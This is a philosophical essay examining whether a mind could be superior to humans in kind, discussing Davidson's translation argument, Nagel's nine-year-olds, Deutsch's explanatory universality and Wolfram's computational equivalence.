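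These experiments don't compare the intelligence of beetles and ants, but their results can be explained without supposing that the beetle is cleverer. The beetle also depends on the ants. When Naragon and colleagues kept *Sceptobius* away from ants, the beetles died within about three days, because the stolen compounds also stop them drying out and adults can no longer make their own. *Multiple phenotypic traits as triggers of host attacks towards ant symbionts* describes several other rove beetle species that live among army ants without such a disguise. The ants regularly attack them, and they survive by running away or hiding.

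Suppose everyone who meets an alien visitor gives it food, shelter and whatever else it wants. The visitor may be a superb strategist, or it may be unable to count to ten but give off a scent that makes people treat it as their own baby. Outmanoeuvring us would show that it can exploit a weakness of ours, but not that it is more intelligent. Success at many unfamiliar tasks for which evolution could not have prepared it would be much better evidence of that.

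### Bare brains and people with tools

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks humans will never solve the problem of how physical processes in the brain give rise to consciousness. He suspects that a natural solution exists, but that human minds are cognitively closed to it, as a dog's mind is to prime numbers. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disputes this in an article for The Conversation.

Boudry and his colleague Michael Vlerick say McGinn's claim could mean that humans will never find the true theory, or that they might find it and still be unable to make sense of it. The second would be like *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a computer announces that the answer to the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything is 42, which nobody understands. Quantum theory may already be a little like this. Physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions, though the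 physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it. But a physicist who finds quantum theory baffling is still in a much better position than a chimpanzee, which can't use it at all.

Boudry also distinguishes what an unaided brain can represent from what people can understand with instruments, notation and one another's help. People can't see X-rays, but they can see the images X-rays leave on film. Scientists use equations and computer models because no one can hold the whole climate system in mind. People also use paper to extend their memories, and researchers divide up problems that none of them could solve alone. Anyone who claims that a problem is beyond human understanding must therefore show that no combination of these aids would help, which Boudry thinks McGinn has hardly tried to do.

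He supports this with a story about alien scientists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. They found people with no writing or mathematics, whose beliefs about disease and the heavens were almost all wrong, and reported that these apes could never conceive of curved space. Humans today have the same biology, and some teach curved space to undergraduates.

The story is a good answer to anyone who infers directly from a description of the human brain that some idea is forever beyond it. It's weaker evidence that humans have no limits, because Boudry's examples are all successes, and he could not have listed an idea that humans can never reach.

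Tools may also give people answers they don't understand. In his own Prospect article, Rees imagines a computer that finds a recipe for a room-temperature superconductor, a material that would carry electricity without loss or special cooling, by calculating the properties of millions of candidates. He points out that being able to compute something is not the same as having insight into it. People with enough computers might find the true theory of consciousness and still not understand it, like those who received the answer 42. McGinn would then be wrong if he means that humans cannot find the theory, but right if he means that they cannot understand it.

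Boudry adds an objection from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A dog can't understand the question of whether there is a largest prime, let alone answer it, whereas humans can understand, discuss and improve the question about consciousness. McGinn needs an example of a creature that understands a question but could never understand the answer, and the dog isn't one. Thomas Nagel's imagined community of people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine comes closer.

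Dennett's objection doesn't apply to Wolpert, who is concerned with things people can't even ask about. Boudry admits that nobody can rule these out, but he says that nothing can be said about them and that it is arrogant to presume some will always remain. This goes too far, because people can know that something exists without being able to produce an example. For instance, Euclid's proof guarantees that there are prime numbers too long for anyone ever to write out. Wolpert, however, has no comparable proof that there will always be things people can't ask about.

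### What the other animals are evidence for

Humans understand theories that no teacher could get a chimpanzee to understand, so not every evolved mind can grasp whatever another grasps. Anyone who says that humans could never be in the chimpanzee's position therefore has to point to something special about humans. David Deutsch, for example, holds that humans, unlike chimpanzees, can understand anything that can be understood.

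The formula for updating odds shows why the animals don't settle whether he is right. Let H be the claim that humans have limits like the chimpanzee's, and let the rival claim be that humans have crossed a threshold beyond which no idea is out of reach. We should expect chimpanzees to fail at quantum theory under either claim, under H because every species has limits and under the rival because chimpanzees are below the threshold. Their failure is equally likely either way, so it doesn't change the odds of H. The same holds for dogs, ants and paramecia, and would hold for a billion more species.

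If humans met another civilisation with language, writing and science, and found that it could not grasp some idea that people find easy, that would be strong evidence against the threshold. But humans are the only species known to have science.

The comparison with animals shows that such limits are possible, but not whether they are probable. Brains use a lot of energy, which is some reason to expect limits. The success of physics is some reason to think that human thought is much more general than life on the savannah required. Nobody knows how to weigh these considerations against each other, so Rees's "could be" is justified, but Wolpert goes beyond his evidence when he writes that humans are "almost surely" limited in the kinds of abilities they have.

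The last step of the argument, from human limits to a being that lacks them, has a further problem. If every evolved species has limits, then an evolved alien has them too. Rees suggests that some aliens may perceive reality in ways that humans can't conceive, but those aliens might be equally unable to conceive of something that people find obvious. They would then be strange in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's sense, but not necessarily superior. Comparing humans with chimpanzees makes it easy to imagine ranking all minds on a single scale, because humans know of no theory that chimpanzees understand and humans don't, but humans and aliens might not rank so neatly.

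A being could also be vastly superior to us even if humans could eventually understand everything it had discovered. Boudry suggests that scientists may never reach a hard limit, but may find that each advance takes more effort than the last, like people wading into a bog. A visitor that could make the same advances a thousand times faster would be vastly superior to us.

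## Whether a mind beyond human understanding is a coherent idea

Rees and Wolpert assumed that the phrase "a thought no human could ever understand" means something. Some philosophers suspect that it is meaningless, like "north of the North Pole". If they are right, nothing could be superior to humans in kind, and facts about brains or chimpanzees would be irrelevant to the question.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson made the best-known argument for this view in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He was arguing against conceptual relativism, the doctrine that different groups may have concepts so unlike that nobody could translate one group's beliefs into another's language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had claimed that the Hopi language contains a view of reality that English cannot express. Davidson pointed out that Whorf used English to explain what Hopi sentences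 mean. This objection doesn't apply to Wolpert, who admits that nobody could give an example of what he has in mind. But Davidson's main argument applies to all speakers, including aliens.

### Davidson's argument from translation

Applied to the visitor, the argument runs:

1. A being has complex thoughts only if it speaks a language.
2. An activity counts as speaking a language only if we could interpret it in our own.
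3. We can interpret speakers only if we find them right, by our lights, about most things.
4. So nothing that we could never translate counts as a thinker, and any thinker that we can translate agrees with us about most things.

A person who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must intend to present himself as believing it. Davidson thought it unlikely that we could credit anyone with so specific a belief without translating their words. The first premise seems too strong for simple thoughts, since most dog owners would say their dog believes its dinner is in the cupboard. It is more plausible for thoughts about odd perfect numbers, because it is hard to say what would show that a creature had such a thought if it had no way to express it.

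A quick defence of the second premise is that any evidence that we can't interpret an activity is also evidence that it isn't speech. Davidson believed the premise but found this defence inadequate, because it makes translatability into a familiar language part of the definition of "language" without giving a reason. He therefore looked for another way to say what a language is.

One suggestion was that a language organises the world. People can organise the shoes and shirts in a closet because there are several things to sort, but nobody would know how to organise the closet itself, or the Pacific Ocean. So a language that organised the world would have to sort the objects and experiences in it. If it sorted the same ones as English, it would have enough in common with English for translation to begin.

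Another suggestion was that a language fits the world, meaning that its speakers' theories agree with all possible evidence. Davidson replied that this amounts to saying that the theories are true. An alien system of concepts would then be one that is "largely true but not translatable", and he denied that we understand truth apart from translation. Here he relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that a satisfactory theory of truth for a language must yield a statement of this form for every sentence:

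"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The second half translates the German sentence into English. If English speakers could never translate a visitor's sentence, they could never complete such a statement for it, so Davidson saw little hope of making sense of the sentence's truth.

This is the weakest step in Davidson's argument. Tarski's condition tells us when a theory of truth we have written is satisfactory. It doesn't follow that a sentence can be true only if we are able to write such a theory. Nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs for well over a thousand years, but the inscriptions were still true or false. Davidson could answer that someone could have translated them, as scholars eventually did. But then the premise depends on who the translator may be and how intelligent.

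The third premise comes from the way people understand one another. Ketches and yawls are sailing boats that differ mainly in the position of the smaller mast. If a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch go by and says "Look at that handsome yawl", he probably uses the word "yawl" differently from us and has made no mistake about the mast. We adjust the meaning we give his word to keep his beliefs sensible. Anyone interpreting an unknown language must do this on a much larger scale, because at first the only evidence is which sentences the speakers accept and when. Davidson called this policy charity and said that it is "forced on us". Without it, an interpreter could give the words any meaning and treat every mismatch as the speaker's mistake.

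### Saturnian and Plutonian

Davidson considered a possible objection to his argument, in which we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Plutonian would then seem to be a language we cannot understand.

If both translations were perfect, we could do one after the other, so the chain works only if something is lost at each link. If each translation kept nine sentences in ten and lost the rest at random, less than a tenth of the original would remain after 22 translations.

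Davidson asked how we would know that the Saturnian was translating anything. It might tell us so, but then we should wonder whether we had understood its Saturnian correctly. That worry would be reasonable at first, but after years of successful conversation about weather, trade and engineering, it would be odd to doubt our translation only when the Saturnian mentioned its work as an interpreter. By the principle of charity, we should take speakers to be right about most things, presumably including what work they do. Davidson's reply also concerns how we could know that Plutonian is a language, and leaves open whether it is one.

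### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel read Davidson as committed to the claim that everything that exists must be something we could possibly conceive. Nagel wrote that this claim seems "crazily self-important" at first sight, since humans are a small part of the universe.

In his reconstruction, his opponents reasoned that we have to use very general ideas, such as existence or truth, to speak of things we could never conceive. But they thought those general ideas apply only to what is covered by our more specific ideas of the kinds of thing that can exist.

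Nagel answered by imagining people whose mental age stays at nine for life. They know what "exist" and "true" mean and can talk about much of the world, but they will never understand Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism. If one of them argued that nothing lies beyond what she and her kind can conceive, she would be wrong, because the equations would still hold even if no ordinary adult had ever lived. Higher beings might likewise understand things we never could, and we would then be making the same mistake if we argued that nothing lies beyond what we can conceive.

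A reader of the website AskPhilosophers objected that real nine-year-olds are very clever and lack only time and information, so someone with a nine-year-old's brain and decades of study might master the equations. The philosopher Stephen Maitzen (2013) replied that a brain can store and calculate only so much, and asked why its capacity to understand should not be finite too. His reply does little to show that there are ideas we could never grasp, because it considers the brain without its tools, as McGinn did. But Nagel's argument needs only a coherent description of people who can speak and reason but can't learn everything that others know, whether or not real children fit it. Whether adult humans resemble such people depends on human abilities, and the meanings of words can't settle it.

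### Who counts as "us"

Terence Rajivan Edward pointed out in *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009) that Nagel never defines "us". From the examples, Edward took the word to cover anyone whose mental faculties are not dramatically better or worse than Nagel's own. What is possibly conceivable by us then includes whatever such a person could learn to conceive. For example, people who have never seen snow may be unable to conceive of snow falling, but they can acquire the idea by seeing some. What is possibly conceivable by us excludes anything a person could conceive only after their mind had dramatically improved, because that person would no longer be one of us.

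Without these definitions, the two sides could easily end up arguing about different claims. If "we" included all our descendants, whatever kind of brain they had, the higher beings might be among them, and Nagel would have much less to object to. Under Edward's definitions, Nagel is attacking the claim that no being could be superior to humans in kind.

Edward's main complaint is that Nagel never discusses Davidson's appeal to Tarski. Edward thinks Nagel therefore explains only why people naturally expect some things to be beyond their understanding, much as someone might argue against determinism by explaining why belief in free will comes naturally. Nagel does omit Tarski, but the example of the nine-year-olds is a stronger objection to Davidson than Edward allows, because the nine-year-olds could use Tarski too. They could demand a translation of every adult sentence into terms they understand,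 find none for Maxwell's equations, and conclude that physicists are just making noises. Davidson needs to explain why we can trust the same reasoning when it would mislead them, and he doesn't.

Edward's *Has Nagel uncovered a form of idealism?* extends Nagel's example to the mind itself. A philosopher might discover some feature of mental life that people with a permanent mental age of nine could not conceive, even though their own minds have it. Similarly, a higher being might know something about our minds that we could not conceive.

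### Truths we could state but not grasp

Edward also offered Davidson a way to agree with Nagel. In Edward's example, a child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign because the opponent can force checkmate in four moves. Both players explain how, using only words the child knows, such as "king" and "move", and demonstrate it on the board. The child can follow simpler cases but not this one, and tests show that it never will. So a person's language may contain the words for a truth the person can't understand. Davidson could hold that every truth in an alien language has an English translation, and admit that humans would never understand some of them.

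The example separates translating from understanding, but it doesn't show that one mind can be superior in kind to another. In a shorter piece, *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*, Edward says that the four-move explanations are too long for the child. Length is a matter of degree, and the child might need only a better memory to understand them.

Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, gives an extreme example of a truth that is simply too long to state, which is the distance between every pair of sand grains on Earth. With about 10^24 grains, there are some 5 × 10^47 distances, and a person who had read out one a second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^18. Anyone could state any part of this truth, even though nobody will ever state all of it. Hofweber contrasts such facts with completely ineffable ones, which we could not think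 or state even with unlimited time and memory. An alien that could think about a completely ineffable fact would be superior to us in kind.

Hofweber sees no contradiction in talking about facts that nobody can state, because saying something about a fact, such as that we can't state it, is different from stating it. He nevertheless doubts that there are any such facts, and argues that the case for them rests on an assumption we have good, though not conclusive, reason to reject. But if there are none, reality fits human thought suspiciously well. In a separate essay, Hofweber (2018) defends the view that human minds in particular are central to reality, and grants that this should seem somewhat absurd.

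The visitor might also have words for things that English can't describe. The philosopher Matti Eklund calls a language alien if it can present features of reality that no human language can. *How to Speak an Alien Language* (2026) replies with a story about angels who use the word "flurg" for one of these features. English speakers could coin a word and stipulate that it refers to whatever the angels call "flurg". Eklund objects that the new word would not represent the thing the way the angels' word does. The article answers that the only unavoidable difference is psychological. Humans could represent whatever the angels represent, but they might lack direct understanding, which means grasping what a sentence says just by hearing it.

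This creates a dilemma for Davidson's second premise, depending on what counts as translation. If borrowing the word "flurg" is enough, we could probably translate any language, and the premise excludes hardly anyone. The premise excludes far more if a translation has to leave us understanding what the visitor thinks, but then there is little reason to believe it. By that standard, the child at the chessboard could conclude that the players' explanation is not speech because the child doesn't understand it.

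### The omniscient interpreter

Davidson also asked how a being that knew everything would interpret us. Reynolds (1993), in *Skeptical hypotheses and 'omniscient' interpreters*, defends a version of the argument, which in outline is:

1. An omniscient interpreter could work out what any believer believes.
2. Interpreters must agree with most of the beliefs that they attribute to someone.
3. Everything that an omniscient interpreter believes is true.
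4. So most of what any believer believes is true.

Davidson was arguing against the sceptic, who says that our beliefs about the world might be coherent and still almost entirely false. But the second premise applies to any interpreter. If it is right, even a fallible visitor could not understand us while thinking us wrong about nearly everything.

Reynolds supports the premise with the example of a man who doesn't know what clouds or the sun are made of. The man still knows that clouds bring rain, that the sun gives light and heat, and that he can't hit either with a stone. If he denied all this, and also denied that clouds appear in the sky, we would have no reason to say his beliefs were about clouds. A visitor would have to credit us with similar everyday knowledge before it could identify our mistakes about physics.

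Reynolds adds that "most" doesn't refer to a count of beliefs, since nobody knows how to count them, and that an interpreter may find that its subjects have no beliefs about topics the interpreter knows well. The visitor could therefore see us much as adults see toddlers, as right about most of what we believe but ignorant of nearly everything it knows.

But a superior interpreter might not need charity. It might read our beliefs directly from our brains and find most of them false. Reynolds tests this by imagining aliens who raise exact replicas of human beings in empty space and feed their senses the signals that their twins on Earth receive. One replica appears to eat without food and drive without a car. At first sight she is wrong about almost everything. Reynolds denies this, partly because the replica has slowly adjusted to the surroundings that the aliens really provide, and goes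 hungry or gets hurt if she responds wrongly. Many people will still think she is mistaken about the car. If they are right, a visitor with good enough brain scanners could find us massively mistaken too.

Other critics question the step from the imaginary interpreter to actual beliefs. Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected that a world containing an omniscient interpreter might be very different from ours, so her verdict there would show nothing about us. Reynolds replies that we need only imagine a world exactly like ours except for whatever the interpreter's presence requires. Goldberg (2003) examines the related charge that the argument proves only that most beliefs could be true.

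Ward (1989), in *Skepticism and Davidson's Omniscient Interpreter Argument*, raises a problem that matters more for the visitor, which is that a person who met an omniscient being might be unable to interpret its speech and decide that it had no language. Ward answers that the argument requires only that people could interpret such a being in principle, and that there could be an omniscient speaker of the person's own language. This may be enough to answer the sceptic, but it is little help to someone who meets a being that speaks another language.

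Davidson said that he would neglect asymmetries, where speakers of one language can translate another but not the reverse. We should expect such an asymmetry between humans and a superior being. His idea of an omniscient interpreter makes this neglect harder to defend. According to Edward (2026), in *Summary of some responses to Donald Davidson's omniscient interpreter argument against skepticism*, Davidson thinks that people's words mean whatever someone learning their language from scratch would take them to mean. If the learner may be omniscient, the superior being's speech could have a definite meaning that no human would ever work out.

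### A silent engineer and a fluent one

Suppose that linguists study a visitor's sounds for a century without interpreting any of them, while its machines purify seawater and steer asteroids. Davidson's argument seems to imply that if we could never interpret the sounds, we have no reason to call them speech. In practice, interpreters could also use the visitor's behavior as evidence. A visitor that fetches a tool whenever a pump stops appears to want the pump to run and to believe that the tool will help. If it makes the same sound each time, that sound might be the first word linguists translate.

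If linguists tried for a century to translate the visitor's sentences and failed, Davidson would have to treat its machines like the rove beetle's entry into the ants' nest, as an effective performance with no thought behind it. Nagel could say that there is thought behind the machines which we can't follow. Edward's distinction adds that the sentences might have English translations too hard for humans to find. Nagel and Edward give the better account, because the linguists' own limits could explain the failure. We might learn from the machines how capable the visitor is without learning what it thinks, if it thinks at all.

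Another visitor might speak perfect English but be unable to explain its physics to us. This visitor would easily pass Davidson's test, because he allowed that translation can fail in places as long as it succeeds widely enough to make the failures intelligible. We might know that the visitor's engine runs on something it calls flurg, how much is left in the tank and what happens when the tank is empty, without knowing what flurg is.

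Davidson held that when translation fails only in part, we never have to say that the other speaker has different concepts, because we could say instead that it has different opinions. This is hard to accept when the speaker tells us in fluent English that we lack one of its concepts, since the principle of charity, on which we interpret speakers as mostly right, would favour believing it.

In Nagel's comparison, we stand to this visitor as his nine-year-olds stand to us. On Edward's account, the visitor's explanation might use only ordinary English words, like the explanation at the chessboard, and then more time and paper might help us understand it. If the explanation depends on a concept that no human could be taught, we are cognitively closed to it. Davidson's argument doesn't rule out that possibility, because the visitor shares so much else with us.

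### Superior beings that we could translate

Even if Davidson's argument were sound, it would rule out only thinkers whose language we could never translate. It sets no limit on how fast a thinker can be, how much it can remember or how many truths it can discover. An alien could write a trillion-line proof about odd perfect numbers in ordinary mathematical notation, which we would not need to translate. It could also agree with us about everyday matters such as rain and bread and still outperform humanity in every science.

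A being that failed Davidson's test could also be vastly superior, because the definition concerns performance at tasks, not thought. Such a being could win every war and cure every disease even if philosophers didn't consider it a thinker.

Davidson wrote that if we can't intelligibly say that conceptual schemes differ, we can't intelligibly say that they are all the same either, so he did not claim that all speakers share our concepts.

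## Whether human understanding already has no ceiling

A mind beyond human understanding may be a coherent idea and still be impossible, because human understanding may have no limit for another mind to exceed. The physicist David Deutsch argues this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in reply to Rees's comparison of humans with chimpanzees. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion between critics and defenders, quotes the passage. In outline:

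1. If another being understands something that we can't, it either has more speed and memory than we do or has a different kind of understanding.
2. We can make up for a lack of speed and memory with computers, as people have long done with pencil and paper.
3. If something remained beyond us even with that help, part of the world would be inexplicable, and believing in such a part is like believing in the supernatural.
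4. So no being is superior to us in kind.

The Greeks explained winter by the myth of Persephone, who spent part of each year in the underworld. Deutsch writes that if we wanted a realm that only superhumans could explain, we could have kept that myth.

If he is right, humans have explanatory universality. Deutsch builds this claim on computational universality, which is much better established.

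### One machine that can imitate the rest

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a simple computer. It reads one square of a paper tape, writes or erases a symbol, moves to a neighbouring square and repeats, following a fixed table of rules. A different table gives a different machine. Turing showed that one particular table produces a machine that can imitate all the others, if someone first writes the other machine's table on its tape. A person with a pencil can follow this table too, so people are computationally universal if they have enough paper and time.

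According to the Church–Turing thesis, these machines can carry out any procedure that consists of following definite rules. Nobody can prove this, because "procedure" is an everyday word, but every serious attempt to define it has led to the same set of computations. Deutsch makes a further claim about physics. He holds that a universal computer with enough time and memory could perform any computation that any physical object, living or not, can perform. If so, a universal computer could simulate the visitor's brain, whatever it is made of.

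In Joseph Walker's podcast *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch said that even his washing machine contains a universal computer, because manufacturers now find it cheaper to program a general chip than to build a special circuit. The psychologist Steven Pinker replied that nobody should try to play video games on it. Both are right, because the chip could compute every frame of a game if given enough memory, but each frame might take years.

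Sam Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, asked Deutsch why a superintelligent alien should have any more success teaching us than we would have teaching quantum computation to a chicken. Deutsch answered that explanations are a form of information and that Turing's way of processing information is basically the only one, so brains can differ only in speed, memory and what they know. The chicken has too little memory, and it doesn't know how to learn a language or what an explanation is.

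### Following the rules without seeing the point

A small child could work out the logical "and" by following a rule with red and black cards, where red stands for "true". If the two cards in front of her are both red, she lays down a red one, and otherwise she lays down a black one. With similar rules for "or" and "not", and a way to store the results, she could carry out any computation that a chip can. Given enough cards and time, she could check every step of the visitor's proof about odd perfect numbers without learning anything about numbers.

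A contributor to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argues that in kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic, so he could in principle have done any computation. But he would have had no idea why he was doing it, and he could not have worked out a rule again if he had forgotten it.

The philosopher John Searle described an adult in the same position, a man in a closed room who follows written instructions for answering messages in Chinese. His answers are fluent, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Some philosophers reply that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Even if they are right, this doesn't help Deutsch, because he needs the human to understand. Someone who simulated the visitor's brain with pencil and paper might be part of a system that understood the proof, much as a single neuron is part of a mathematician. Deutsch quotes Einstein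 as saying that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was, but Einstein used his pencil differently. He read what he had written and could then reason further with it in his head.

People can also understand things without computing them. The Ackermann function is a rule for combining two whole numbers. Its value for 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits, and nobody could ever write out its value for 5 and 5. Mathematicians can still prove that this value is finite and explain how the rule leads to it.

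Deutsch agrees that computing and understanding are different. In *David Deutsch*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if the laws of physics contained a function nobody could evaluate, physicists could still name it and study its properties. They would be unable to make some predictions but could still understand the world. Some of his supporters are less careful about this distinction. The essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* treats our power to explain as something that "falls out of" the Church–Turing thesis. That power doesn't follow from the thesis if the child with the cards can compute everything without understanding any of it.

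### A second that takes 32 million years

Suppose that the visitor has a machine that takes 10^15 steps a second, and that a person works through the same steps at one a second:

10^15 steps ÷ 1 step per second = 10^15 seconds ≈ 32 million years

The person would need about 32 million years, without sleep, to do what the machine does in one second. In eighty years a person could take about 2.5 billion steps, which the machine would finish in 2.5 millionths of a second. If all eight billion people on Earth could divide up the 10^15 steps the machine takes in a second, they could finish in about 35 hours, but each person would see only about 125,000 steps.

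None of this surprises Deutsch, who always makes an exception for speed and memory and says we can borrow both from machines. A critic in the online discussion objects that a universal computer needs unlimited memory, which no human has, so "there is no jump to infinity". A defender replies that people can make more memory whenever they need it. This is true of paper and disks, but people also have to hold several ideas in mind at once to see how they fit together.

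The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), puts an adult's working memory at five to seven items. He connects this limit with our trouble following deeply nested sentences. "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught escaped" is grammatical, but most people have to read it twice. An explanation might consist of fifty ideas that make sense only together, and writing it down would help less than it does with a long sum. But people get round the limit by packing many ideas into one. A physicist who thinks "magnetic field" uses one item for something that took her a year to learn. Nobody has found an explanation that can't be packed this way, though such an explanation would be hard to recognise.

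### Finding the explanation

A universal computer runs whatever program someone gives it, but an explainer has to come up with the explanation. Deutsch made a similar distinction when he told Pinker that a universal machine comes with almost no knowledge, and that the real problem is creating the knowledge needed to program it.

If the visitor's explanation can be written in English, a machine could in principle produce it without any insight, by printing every possible text from the shortest upwards. But with 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 texts of just a hundred characters. Printing them all at 10^15 a second would take about 10^128 seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Someone would also have to pick out the right text.

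Deutsch thinks that people guess at explanations and then criticise their guesses. This leaves open whether humans can guess every explanation there is. He gave Pinker an example of a mind that could not. People designing a machine in 1900 to find new ways of making electricity would not have known that the uranium atom offered one. If they had made the machine incapable of thinking about uranium, it would never have invented nuclear power, and it would eventually have run out of ideas without knowing why. Deutsch used the example to argue that a creative mind needs freedom to think about anything. But humans could have a similar blind spot, and to us it would seem like an ordinary unsolved problem.

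Deutsch's view of chimpanzees makes this harder for him to dismiss. He told Harris that a chimpanzee's brain is not much smaller than ours, and guessed that extremely fine surgery could give it the knowledge it needs to learn language and create explanations as people do. So he thinks a brain can have nearly all the necessary hardware and still be unable to create explanations because it lacks the right program. Even on his account, then, computational universality is not enough for explanatory universality. Some other being might have a better program than humans, as humans have a better one than chimpanzees.

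Deutsch's answer is that the ability to explain things is all or nothing. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he writes that creativity, consciousness and related abilities seem to have arrived in humans in a single jump. He knows of no plausible argument that they come at different levels, so he "tentatively" assumes that they don't. Number systems show what such a jump could look like. Roman numerals need new symbols for larger and larger numbers, while the digits 0 to 9 are enough to write any whole number. But no finite string of those digits is exactly equal to the square root of 2. Our ancestors might likewise have made a jump that opened up a huge range of explanations but not all of them.

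Patel doubted that all humans can explain what the cleverest can. He said that between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and could not add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch thought this was far too many people for brain defects to be the cause. He attributed the difference to knowledge, culture and desire, and compared these people to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. When Patel mentioned that identical twins raised apart have similar IQ scores, Deutsch suggested, without offering evidence, that some unknown feature of how adults treat them might be responsible. If we can always say that a person who fails to learn something lacked the right knowledge or desire, no failure could count against Deutsch's theory. But Patel's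 figures don't refute it either, because they measure what people have learned, which may be less than they could learn with unlimited time and good teaching.

### The comparison with the supernatural

Deutsch moves too quickly from "inexplicable to us" to "inexplicable". Nagel's nine-year-olds will never understand Maxwell's equations, but that doesn't make electricity supernatural. The visitor might understand its own physics clearly, and its theory, unlike the myth of Persephone, could make precise predictions.

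Like Rees and Wolpert, the science writer John Horgan expects evolved brains to have limits. In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, he argues that denying this is more irrational than accepting it. He thinks we have already reached one limit in quantum mechanics, which physicists use even though it doesn't make sense to them. Deutsch says that it makes perfect sense if a particle follows every path open to it, each in a different universe. Horgan asks whether this can be an explanation when so few other physicists find it compelling. But an explanation can be good even when few experts accept it, as was the case in 1550, when very few astronomers believed that the Earth moves.

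Deutsch's better argument concerns the burden of proof. He told Patel that calling something permanently beyond us without giving a reason is a bad explanation, because people could say the same about anything. For example, someone could claim that a robot had replaced Patel a minute earlier and was about to recite a fixed script. Mathematicians accept that some questions are undecidable because they have proofs, not because it would be arrogant to expect an answer to everything. This is a fair criticism of Wolpert. But Deutsch also needs a reason for his claim that nothing is beyond us, and he admitted to Patel that no experiment could disprove his view that all interesting problems are soluble.

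Deutsch bases this on what he calls the momentous dichotomy, which holds that either the laws of nature forbid something or people can achieve it with the right knowledge. If people could never achieve something, whatever they knew, that would itself be a regularity in nature, and so a matter of natural law. Harris tested this with a story about two surgeons on an island with a friend who has appendicitis. They know exactly how to operate, but everything on the island has the consistency of soft cheese. Deutsch agreed that perhaps no knowledge would be enough to save the patient there, and counted this as a restriction that the laws of physics impose on people in that place.

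A human brain could be like that island. The visitor might have the right knowledge and explain it patiently, and we might still have nothing in our heads from which to build the idea. Something from outside might supply what we lack, just as a boat bringing a scalpel could still save the patient.

### Adding to the brain

Deutsch argues that technology could overcome the brain's limits by enlarging it. Suppose, as Rees suspects, that aliens have special tissue for concepts that humans lack. Deutsch pointed out to Patel that this tissue could affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals. A device that worked out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could do the same job, so a person with that device could have the concepts too.

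This is a strong reply because it would work even if nobody understood the concepts beforehand. Surgeons could copy the structure of the alien tissue the way someone can copy a page in a language they can't read. But the reply assumes that the device could be joined to a human brain without ruining it, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

It also changes what Deutsch is claiming. Harris had described the claim as one about "human beings as we currently are". A friendly review of the book on the website Fourmilab includes computers, and perhaps descendants who surpass us intellectually, among the tools with which humans might explain everything. If such descendants count, hardly anyone has reason to disagree with Deutsch. Chimpanzees would also have no ceiling by that standard, since he thinks surgery could turn one into a person.

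A defender can answer that humans could design the surgery themselves, whereas chimpanzees would have to wait for someone else to do it. This important difference may justify saying that humanity has no permanent ceiling, but it doesn't show that present-day humans have none. The contributor who wrote about his kindergarten self accepts that he might come to understand anything if engineers enlarged his brain slowly enough for the new parts to feel like his own. He adds that his future self could not explain it to his present self, any more than he could have explained semiconductor physics to himself at five.

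What the engineers had added matters more than whether he would still be human or still be himself. More speed and memory alone would make him superior to us in degree, but the ability to grasp ideas that we never could would make him superior in kind, as it would an alien born with it. In that case, Deutsch's reply would show that we could become such beings, not that they can't exist.

### Storms that compute as well as brains

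Wolfram, in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* (2022), goes further than Deutsch in putting different kinds of intelligence on the same level. He imagines a spacecraft that finds swirling patterns on a planet, like Jupiter's Great Red Spot. It sends down a probe, and the pattern changes slightly. It sends another, and soon there is a kind of conversation. The craft then returns to Earth, sends a radio signal and gets an answer from a mobile phone mast. We would credit only Earth with intelligence, but Wolfram points out that physical processes produce the replies in both places.

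Wolfram relies on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the claim that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple carries out computations as sophisticated as those of any other system. His evidence comes from experiments with very short programs. One of these, rule 30, colours each cell in a row black or white according to the colours of three neighbouring cells in the row above. Its pattern is so irregular that people use it to generate random-looking numbers, and Wolfram says that we still don't understand some fairly basic things about it. The principle is a generalisation from such cases, not a theorem.

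If Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence is true, the weather's computations are as sophisticated as a human brain's, and Wolfram is willing to call the weather an alien intelligence. Computational sophistication would then have a ceiling that humans, storms and an alien visitor have all reached, so by this measure none of them could be more intelligent than the others.

This is a good reason not to measure intelligence by computational sophistication. No storm has proved a theorem or designed a bridge. Wolfram suggests that engineers might one day use an electrical storm to solve equations, but someone would have to find a way to input the equations and read off the answer. A vastly superior being has to outperform us at tasks, and two systems can be equal in computational sophistication even if one of them performs no tasks.

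In his 2025 essay, Wolfram says that the principle doesn't settle what a bigger brain could do. Many processes are computationally irreducible, which means that the only general way to find out what they will do is to go through every step. Brains survive by finding exceptions. For example, someone who wants the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 could add them one at a time, or multiply 1,000,000 by 1,000,001 and halve the result to get 500,000,500,000. Wolfram calls such shortcuts pockets of reducibility, and sees scientific progress as the discovery of more of them.

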